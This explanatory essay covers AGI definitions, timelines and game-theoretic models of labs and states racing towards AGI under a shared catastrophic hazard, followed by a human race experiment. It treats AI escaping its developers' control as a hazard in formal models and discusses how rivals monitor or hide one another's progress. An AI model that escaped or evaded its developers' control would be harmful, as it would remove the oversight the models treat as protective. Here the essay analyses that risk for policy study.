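# How AI developers and governments behave when nobody knows when AGI will arrive

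## The decisions, the deciders and what they do not know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and governments are deciding whether to help them, restrain them or keep the technology away from other countries. Many of these decisions are expensive and hard to reverse. The people making them do not know when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or what their rivals can and will do.

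### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an AI's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, using the kinds of task that psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

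A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. An AI that made up for its missing memory by keeping good notes might outperform people at most paid work and still score zero on one of the ten abilities. A system with all the abilities of an educated adult might lack the specialised know-how that employers pay for. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

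This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "We're into the AGI era now" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

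ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of learning, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar game worlds without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its hidden reasoning from step to step. On the second setup, it also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the game worlds are small and follow fixed rules, while the real world is large and unpredictable.

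Some people think the debate about when AGI will arrive is years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were not very clever but were general. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. The policy analyst Helen Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When it was far away, everyone could use the term and mean roughly the same thing. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others, and she would rather drop the word. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on planning for AI, defends the word with a similar image. Hikers who see a cloud on the mountain are right to bring ropes, even if they will never agree on which step took them inside.

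Whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce that it has arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the timing affects company valuations and triggers or defers regulation. A promise in OpenAI's charter also depends on the definition. The company said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can tell whether that condition is met without defining AGI and estimating the probability that it will arrive by a given date.

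### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when AGI, or another stated milestone, will arrive. People often reduce it to one year, which loses most of the information. Forethought's essay reproduces the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of AI reaching that level by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The essay's author had a median of 2038, for a somewhat different milestone. Forecasts like these change quickly, and the dates matter less here than the shape of the distribution, which has a peak in the near future followed by a very long tail.

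A minister who hears "2030" will probably plan for AGI to arrive between 2029 and 2031, but one who sees the full probability distribution has to plan for it arriving either during this government or several governments from now.

### Who decides what

A company's leaders decide how much computing power to buy, what to train with it and when to release the result. Brockman's interview has examples of each. Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 of the specialised chips known as GPUs. The company cancelled Sora, its video product, to concentrate on fewer things. It finished GPT-4 in 2022 and waited about six months to launch it. Researchers choose which problems to work on, run the tests their leaders rely on, and can object or leave. Investors decide whether to keep supplying money.

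In government, ministers set the direction and negotiate with other states, officials draft the rules and advise, and legislators pass or block laws and budgets. Together they decide whether to regulate AI companies, fund them, restrict exports and foreign investment, or seek an agreement with rival countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions both to promote innovation at home and to keep key technology from competitors.

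Companies and governments also share the decision of whether to slow down. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. Several public calls to slow AI development followed that year.

Some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company that postpones a launch can launch next month, but one that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot retrieve them. Export controls are only partly reversible. A government can lift them, but Forethought's essay suggests that by 2035 the American controls on AI chips may have backfired by giving China both a reason and the time to build its own chip industry. That would hardly matter if AGI came in 2028, so the same policy can be sensible or self-defeating depending on when AGI arrives.

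### Three unknowns, and an urn

The date of AGI, its danger and the position of rivals are separate questions, and different evidence bears on each. Better forecasting narrows the range of likely dates. It does little to clarify the danger, meaning the chance that AGI escapes its developers' control or that someone uses it to do great harm. Assessing that chance requires safety research. Learning what rivals can do and what they intend takes intelligence work, inspections or trust. A company could know the arrival date to the month and still not know whether its model was safe or whether a competitor would wait.

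Uncertainty about rivals is also unusual because rivals react to what others do. Abraham and colleagues report that in past arms races, uncertainty about the other side's capabilities and intentions pushed everyone to escalate for fear of being exploited. A rival that hurries also makes AGI arrive sooner, so uncertainty about rivals and uncertainty about timing affect each other.

Developers and governments face ambiguity, which means that the odds themselves are unknown or in dispute. A roulette player faces only risk, because the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. The standard illustration of ambiguity is an urn. In the version given by Econport, a teaching site for economics, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you bet on the colour of the ball drawn. Would you rather bet on red or on black? With the same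 urn, would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

Many people take red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. Each choice seems reasonable, but no single set of probabilities fits both. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, so someone who prefers red to black must think the chance of black is below 1/3. In the second choice both bets include yellow, so they differ only in red versus black, and someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think the chance of black is above 1/3. In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know (30 in 90, then 60 in 90).

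In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that this behaviour is deliberate and orderly, even though it violates the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of rational choice. He wrote that people in ambiguous situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst.

Ambiguity can make people more or less careful about AGI, depending on what they think the worst outcome would be. An official who most fears an AI catastrophe will lean towards delay, while a colleague who most fears a foreign government getting AGI first will lean towards speed. Both may be overweighting their worst case in the way Ellsberg described.

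### A benchmark for a rational decision

Calling a decision irrational requires some idea of what a rational one would be. Suppose a decision-maker puts 30% on AGI within three years and 70% on later. She can pay 10 units for a safeguard now, or wait. If AGI arrives within three years and she has no safeguard, the expected damage is 100 units. (That could be a 10% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of damage, so the figure already includes a guess about how dangerous AGI is.) If AGI arrives later, she will need a newer safeguard whatever she does today, so the cost of that one doesn't affect the comparison. The example also makes the generous assumption that the safeguard works.

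Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so she should act. More generally, with probability *p*, damage *D* and cost *C*, acting early is better when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, which means *p* is above *C*/*D*. Here that threshold is 10%, so two advisers who put the chance of early AGI at 15% and 60% should both recommend the safeguard. Ambiguity about *p* affects the decision only when the credible range includes values both above and below the threshold.

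Now change the stakes, or let her take one of the choices back:

| Situation | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 100 | 10 | 30 | Act |
| Damage of 20 | 10 | 6 | Wait |
| Damage of 20, but she recovers 6 of the 10 units if AGI comes later | 5.8 | 6 | Act, barely |
| Damage of 100, but a clear warning always comes in time to build the safeguard | 10 | 3 | Wait |

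The third row shows why a safeguard that can be dismantled is worth trying on weaker evidence, because the loss is 10 units in three cases out of ten and only 4 in the other seven. The last row gives a reasonable argument for waiting, but it depends on a warning arriving in time. If the probability of that is *w*, the expected loss from waiting is 30 − 27*w*, which is below 10 only if *w* is above about 74%. In its essay, Forethought doubts that warnings will be nearly that reliable, since the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses remain.

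The essay also describes a mistake in reasoning that is wrong under every version of this calculation. In its example, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts agree that it might not.

A company can also end up in the second row because most of the damage would fall on other people. Suppose the actual damage is 100, but the company would bear only a fifth of it. Its own loss would be 20, so it waits. The company has judged its own interest correctly, but society is worse off.

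### Equilibrium, and the question of what needs explaining

The best choice for one company or country often depends on what its rivals choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. When everyone in a stadium is standing, for example, nobody sees better than if they all sat, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so they all stay standing. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and the parties need not have agreed to it. Abraham and colleagues argue that the United States and China could get stuck in this way over AGI, with each losing if it changes course alone and both gaining if they change together. Whether they are stuck depends on how each side weighs winning against disaster, which researchers try to work out using formal models of races.

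Incentives and equilibrium can explain a good deal without reference to psychology. Other explanations draw on bounded rationality, signalling or herding. Bounded rationality is making decisions in pursuit of a goal with limited information, time, attention and computing ability. Signalling is acting to reveal something hidden, such as one's intentions or abilities, to people who cannot observe it directly. Herding is doing what others do because they do it, when one's own information alone would have led to a different choice.

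Decisions made for different reasons can look identical from outside. Suppose a company skips the safeguard in the first row of the table, where acting was clearly better for the world. It may stand to bear only a fifth of the damage, or it may expect its rivals to skip theirs. Its leaders may never have done the sum, may want to show investors how confident they are, or may have looked at what everyone else was doing and assumed somebody had checked. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause would help in the first case and might do very little in the last. So for each thing that developers and governments do about AGI, it is worth asking whether incentives alone explain it or whether it needs a behavioural explanation, one that appeals to the limits and habits of human judgement.

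## When rational rivals race: models of competition under a shared danger

Two developers can race towards a disaster they both fear even if neither misjudges anything. Economists and philosophers have built several models of how this happens. In most of them, the players know the odds, calculate correctly and choose what is best for themselves, so their racing needs no psychological explanation.

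### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a capability by luck and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team minds losing depends on the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

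When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance. With *n* teams, enmity *e* and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, each team sets its safety at μ/(*en*), or at 1 if that is lower. This formula gives less safety as *n* grows because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it worries less about what would happen if it won with an unsafe AI, while cutting corners gives it as large an advantage as before.

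Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, which means that capability can add up to 2 points to a team's score and dropping all precautions can add 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the risk in every row, and so does giving teams more information, at least with two teams. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk, because with any more caution the runner-up could profitably cut its own safety and overtake. When capabilities are hidden, teams can't tell that the race is close, so they don't cut safety in response.

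However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little (a low μ). An important limitation of the model is that each team chooses only once, so no team can stop halfway or respond when a rival stops.

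### When a firm would stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that decision. Two firms develop their technology at a steady speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The technology of whichever firm is ahead sets the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Only developing the technology, not using it, creates the hazard, so once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

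If a firm's rival has already stopped development, the firm can stop too and keep a safe stream of profit. Developing a little further would make that stream more valuable but would risk losing all of it. The firm should therefore continue only as long as the percentage gain in value is larger than the percentage chance of losing everything.

To illustrate the effect of a rival, suppose a firm's profit is exp(α*t*₁ − β*t*₂), where *t*₁ is its own years of development and *t*₂ its rival's. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.12, the firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 12% a year. The firm discounts future profit at *r* = 10% a year. For simplicity, each firm decides once, at the start, whether to stop immediately or race forever, and neither reacts to the other.

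A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and shrinks at a rate *k* is worth 1/*k* in total. If both firms stop, only discounting shrinks the stream, so it is worth 1/0.10 = 10. If a firm races alone under a hazard λ of 0.25 a year, discounting and danger shrink the stream by 35% a year, growth adds back 20%, and the total is 1/0.15 = 6.67. The other cases work the same way:

| | Formula | Hazard 0.25 | Hazard 0.15 |
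|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1/*r* | 10 | 10 |
| Race while the rival stops | 1/(*r* + λ − α) | 6.67 | 20 |
| Both race | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 3.70 | 5.88 |
| Stop while the rival races | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 2.13 | 2.70 |

At a hazard of 0.25, a firm does better by stopping if its rival stops (10 against 6.67) and better by racing if its rival races (3.70 against 2.13). This is an assurance game with two equilibria: both firms stop or both race. Compared with racing, stopping gains the firm 3.33 if the rival stops and loses it 1.58 if the rival races, so stopping is the better choice when the chance that the rival stops is above about 32%. A higher hazard lowers this threshold, to 7% at a hazard of 0.50.

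At a hazard of 0.15, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is now worth 20, so a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both race and get 5.88 each, when they would each have got 10 if neither had raced. The switch between the two games comes at a hazard of 0.20, where the danger equals the proportional gain from going on. Below 0.08 there is no dilemma, because both firms are better off if both race than if neither does.

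The right remedy depends on which game developers are in. In an assurance game, convincing each side that the other will stop is enough to prevent a race. In this prisoner's dilemma, a firm has the most to gain from racing when it is sure its rival will stop, so reassurance makes things worse and only penalties or enforcement will help. When company leaders say they would slow down if everyone else did, that doesn't show which game they are in, because players in either game would prefer a joint stop to a joint race.

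The table also implies that stopping is never worthwhile if the rival is going to race regardless, because the payoff in the third row is larger than the one in the fourth at every level of hazard.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the same logic to AGI. In ordinary investment theory, uncertainty favours delay because an investor who waits can avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that waiting gives no such protection here, since a company that holds back still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a company goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI turns out safe with probability 80%, a disaster costs each side 1,000 and the winner takes everything. Going first beats going second once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive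 expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Making the disaster a thousand times worse would leave the 12.5 unchanged. The algebra is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy if the company doesn't. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, only deploying would risk a disaster, and the size of the disaster would affect the choice. Tan also leaves the value of waiting to learn more for future research, so the model casts more doubt on the claim that danger causes delay than on the claim that uncertainty does.

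### Seeing the rival stop

Real firms react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and they prove that the leading technology then ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed at every moment, always wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm keeps expecting to pull ahead, so it overestimates the profit from continuing. No equilibrium goes past the upper limit, because beyond it even a firm racing alone would want to stop. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, the limits are close together, at 0.511 and 0.588 units of time from the start.

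In the example with exponential profits, the two limits coincide, and both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.20. If the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and grows at 10% a year, it reaches 0.20 after 13.9 years, and the chance of a disaster in that time is about 78%. If the firms could bind themselves to a joint stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.08, after 4.7 years and with a 26% chance of disaster. Without such an agreement they continue for longer because each firm's progress lowers its rival's profit by 12% a year, and a firm deciding for itself ignores that loss. Perfect observation therefore prevents an endless race, but the firms still race for longer than they would jointly choose.

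Slow detection can bring the endless race back. Assume again a constant hazard of 0.25, but with a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped first loses ground to its rival and the danger continues. If the delay averages one year, stopping first is still worth 7.48, about twice as much as a race in which neither firm ever stops. The two are worth the same when the delay averages 8.5 years. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, alongside others in which they stop. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, though each would like the other to go first and may hold out for a while. When firms learn of a stop quickly, they gain little by holding out, so they don't go far past the limit.

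These delays look long because the rates in the example are low. If every rate were ten times higher, the break-even delay would be about ten months, which is a more realistic period for a company to hide what it is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm trusts the other to be rational, and allow that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to certain disaster, even when both firms are rational. With intermediate trust, it is an equilibrium for two rational firms to both stop at once, and also for both to race forever. When trust is high, it is worth stopping first in the hope that the rival follows, so an endless race between rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. In the example, with an average detection delay of five years, trust is low when a firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is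 below 52%, and high when it thinks the chance is above 67%.

Better monitoring does not always help here. It makes stopping first less risky, but it does the same for racing on until the rival has demonstrably stopped. If two firms each give the other even odds of being rational and detection takes seven years on average, both can stop immediately, because waiting for proof would take too long. If detection takes five years, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If it takes one year, stopping first is worth the risk again, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 17%. A half-built monitoring system could therefore be worse than none, at least at that level of trust.

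This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, because the information is different. In their model, a team learns how capable its rivals are, and therefore whether cutting corners could change the result, whereas here a firm learns that its rival has stopped and no longer needs to fear falling behind. A monitoring agreement that revealed both might have both effects, and neither model shows which would be stronger.

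### Slowing down instead of stopping

Companies can also slow down instead of stopping permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady speed, which is lower than the top speed of AI development. The firms face a hazard only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research, so if they pause, the hazard continues until safety research catches up. They can avoid it by pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety research can keep up.

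When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazards only pacing is. The boundaries are 0.04 and 0.10 a year, given the profit rates used above, safety research that moves at half of AI's top speed, and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The lower boundary is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together, which is half of 0.20 − 0.12. Below it, the firms prefer to race. Above the upper boundary, a firm in the lead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

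Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms that pace can then move faster and give up less. If safety research moved at 80% of AI's top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.016 and 0.04. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, pausing means years of lost growth while the danger remains, and the leader may keep racing even where pacing would otherwise be stable.

Companies also have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it cannot make up the progress it missed. At a hazard of 0.05 in the example, pacing is stable only if the lag is shorter than 2.8 years, or about three months if all the rates are ten times higher. At hazards below the lower boundary, no lag is short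 enough, and at high hazards pacing can survive any lag. In between, firms could benefit from showing their internal progress to an outside evaluator. They suggest that a body like METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could do this evaluation from inside the companies.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further about countries, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically important tasks) can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and one that pauses has none. For two equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in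 an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as world leadership would be good is above that upper threshold. However, a state that "pauses" in this model goes on competing with maximum safety, and still has about an 18% chance of beating an equal that races. Its restraint can reduce the danger from a racing rival only through that chance of winning. A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning, so racing would again be its best response to a rival that races. There would still be an assurance game, but over a different range of ratios.

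### More rivals, and unequal ones

Most of these results concern two identical players. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled a race with more firms, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. Firms may continue even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. The effects of policy depend on the number of firms. When there are only a few, limiting their computing power can backfire, because a firm with more resources can invest more in safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public AGI project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious.

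Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why rivals go too fast. Each lab counts only its share of the danger it adds, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving earlier. Gan simulates the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field:

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
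|---|---|---|
| Three labs, racing for a prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The prize seems to explain almost all of the risk because of the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If each lab counts all the danger from its own research but still competes for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, so this change alone also greatly reduces the risk. The two causes multiply each other. The levels in the table are also more assumptions than findings. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. With the same settings, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five.

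The models differ on whether one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing a little themselves if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Either way, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

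Inequality between rivals can make restraint harder still. Suppose that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When losing control is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. The stronger state has enough of an advantage to be careful, while the weaker state's best hope is to cut corners when the stronger one does not. If the two states were equal, most of that range would be an assurance game, in which both could pause.

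### When rivals disagree about the hazard

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it, whereas actual developers face ambiguity about it and disagree. Suppose one firm in the worked example puts the hazard at 0.15 and the other at 0.25, and each knows the other's estimate. The first firm sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The second would stop if the first did, but against a racing rival it gets 3.70 from racing and 2.13 from stopping, so the first firm's lower estimate leads both to race.

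To the worried firm, the optimist behaves like the "crazy type" in *Racing to Ruin*, because it will never stop, whatever it observes. Yet the optimist is rational given its estimate of the danger. A joint stop therefore requires each firm to trust its rival's judgement of the hazard as well as its reasoning, which is difficult when experts disagree so widely. Convincing evidence could help, but only if it pointed to a hazard above 0.20. If it persuaded both firms that the hazard was 0.15, they would agree about the danger but face a prisoner's dilemma.

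Firms' decisions also depend on whether stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where existing AI remains dangerous after development ends. A firm then cares about how fast the hazard is growing, since it faces the existing level whether it stops or not. In the example, a constant, permanent hazard of 0.25 would reduce the value of a joint stop from 10 to 2.86, which is less than the 3.70 from a joint race. With so little left to lose, the firms might as well go on. This undermines the hope that companies will stop simply because AI becomes frightening enough. Fear can make them stop only if they fear the next system and stopping would make them safer.

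A race can leave everyone worse off even if developers don't calculate their strategies perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy. Careless developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race where carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, individual and common interests conflict only if the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range everyone is better off being careless, and above it safe behaviour spreads without regulation. The conflict within that range remains when a setback also harms other developers. Experiments are needed to find out how real people behave in such games.

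### When profit is not the only motive

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. That is why their firms can accept a 78% chance of disaster for 20% growth, and why a monopolist would too. Most people who run AI companies presumably also care whether they and their families survive. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took wider losses into account.

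In the worked example with a hazard of 0.15, suppose a disaster causes a firm an additional loss equal to *K* years of its starting profit, through liability or conscience. Racing alone is then worth 20 − 0.6*K*. If *K* is above about 17, racing alone is worth less than the 10 from stopping together, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But if the rival will race regardless, the firm faces the same additional loss whether it races or stops, so *K* makes no difference. A strong enough conscience therefore makes a firm willing to join a slowdown, but gives it no reason to stop alone unless stopping would influence somebody.

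Concern for safety can make a race faster. In Tan's model, a company may believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, which adds what Tan calls a "saviour premium" to going first. The earlier example assumed a deployment cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from a disaster. If the company gives its own AGI an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%, deploying in the rival's place avoids an expected loss of 50. That is more than the deployment cost, so the company should deploy first even if AGI is worth nothing. The rival may also believe that its own AGI would be the safer one, and then each company hurries to deploy before the other.

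## What people do in race experiments

The formal models assume that rivals in a race are calculating. To see how people behave, researchers pay volunteers to play a simplified race and record every choice. The experiment closest to AI development is Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company racing another for "technological supremacy".

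### A race with two speeds

In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a player's company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in each round. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so nobody knows which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

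At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything he earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which he played Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for his group, which is 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tie for first face the same risk, but losers face none, however often they played Unsafe.

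If both players stick to one choice for the whole race, their average earnings are:

| Own choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, there is no dilemma, because Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the table describes an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival, although at 90% Unsafe is only slightly better than Safe against an Unsafe rival. A maximum risk between about 13% and 51% would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played that version. Players could also change their choice from round to round, so they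 had many more options than the table shows.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on a person's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand by offering six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

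The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. With 105 and 136 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about five points in either direction, but a large difference is unlikely. The gamble a person chose did not predict how they played.

The similarity between the two groups is surprising because they faced different risks. A winner who had played Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33% chance of losing everything in the first group and a 51% chance in the second.

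After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. It played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. But they ran the three groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, and the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the three groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

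### What went with Unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round on. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that they chose what to test after seeing the data, which made them more likely to find patterns that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of playing Unsafe divided by the chance of playing Safe) were about 1.8 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe (coefficient 0.607). A player with an even chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. These figures apply to players who had just played Safe themselves and whose lead or deficit was average. For players who had just played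 Unsafe, the odds ratio was about 2.7, though the evidence that the two ratios differ is weak.

The effect is smaller in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The odds ratio is about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, in which case the rival's last move partly reflects how reckless the pair was overall.

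The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result is barely significant, and only if the analysis includes what people did in the first round. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappears and may reverse. The payoffs could also explain the pattern without any fear of losing. A player who expects to lose should play Unsafe anyway, because it pays more in every round and setbacks never affect losers.

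People who opened with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of playing it later, after controlling for the rival's moves and the state of the race, but this difference is also not statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han describe it as early momentum, though it could just as well mean that some people prefer Unsafe throughout. The researchers say clearly that all of these results are associations and do not show causation.

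### Four strategies and a lot of noise

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same move every round. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last move. Simulated players compare their earnings with other players' and tend to adopt whichever strategy earned more, but occasionally switch at random.

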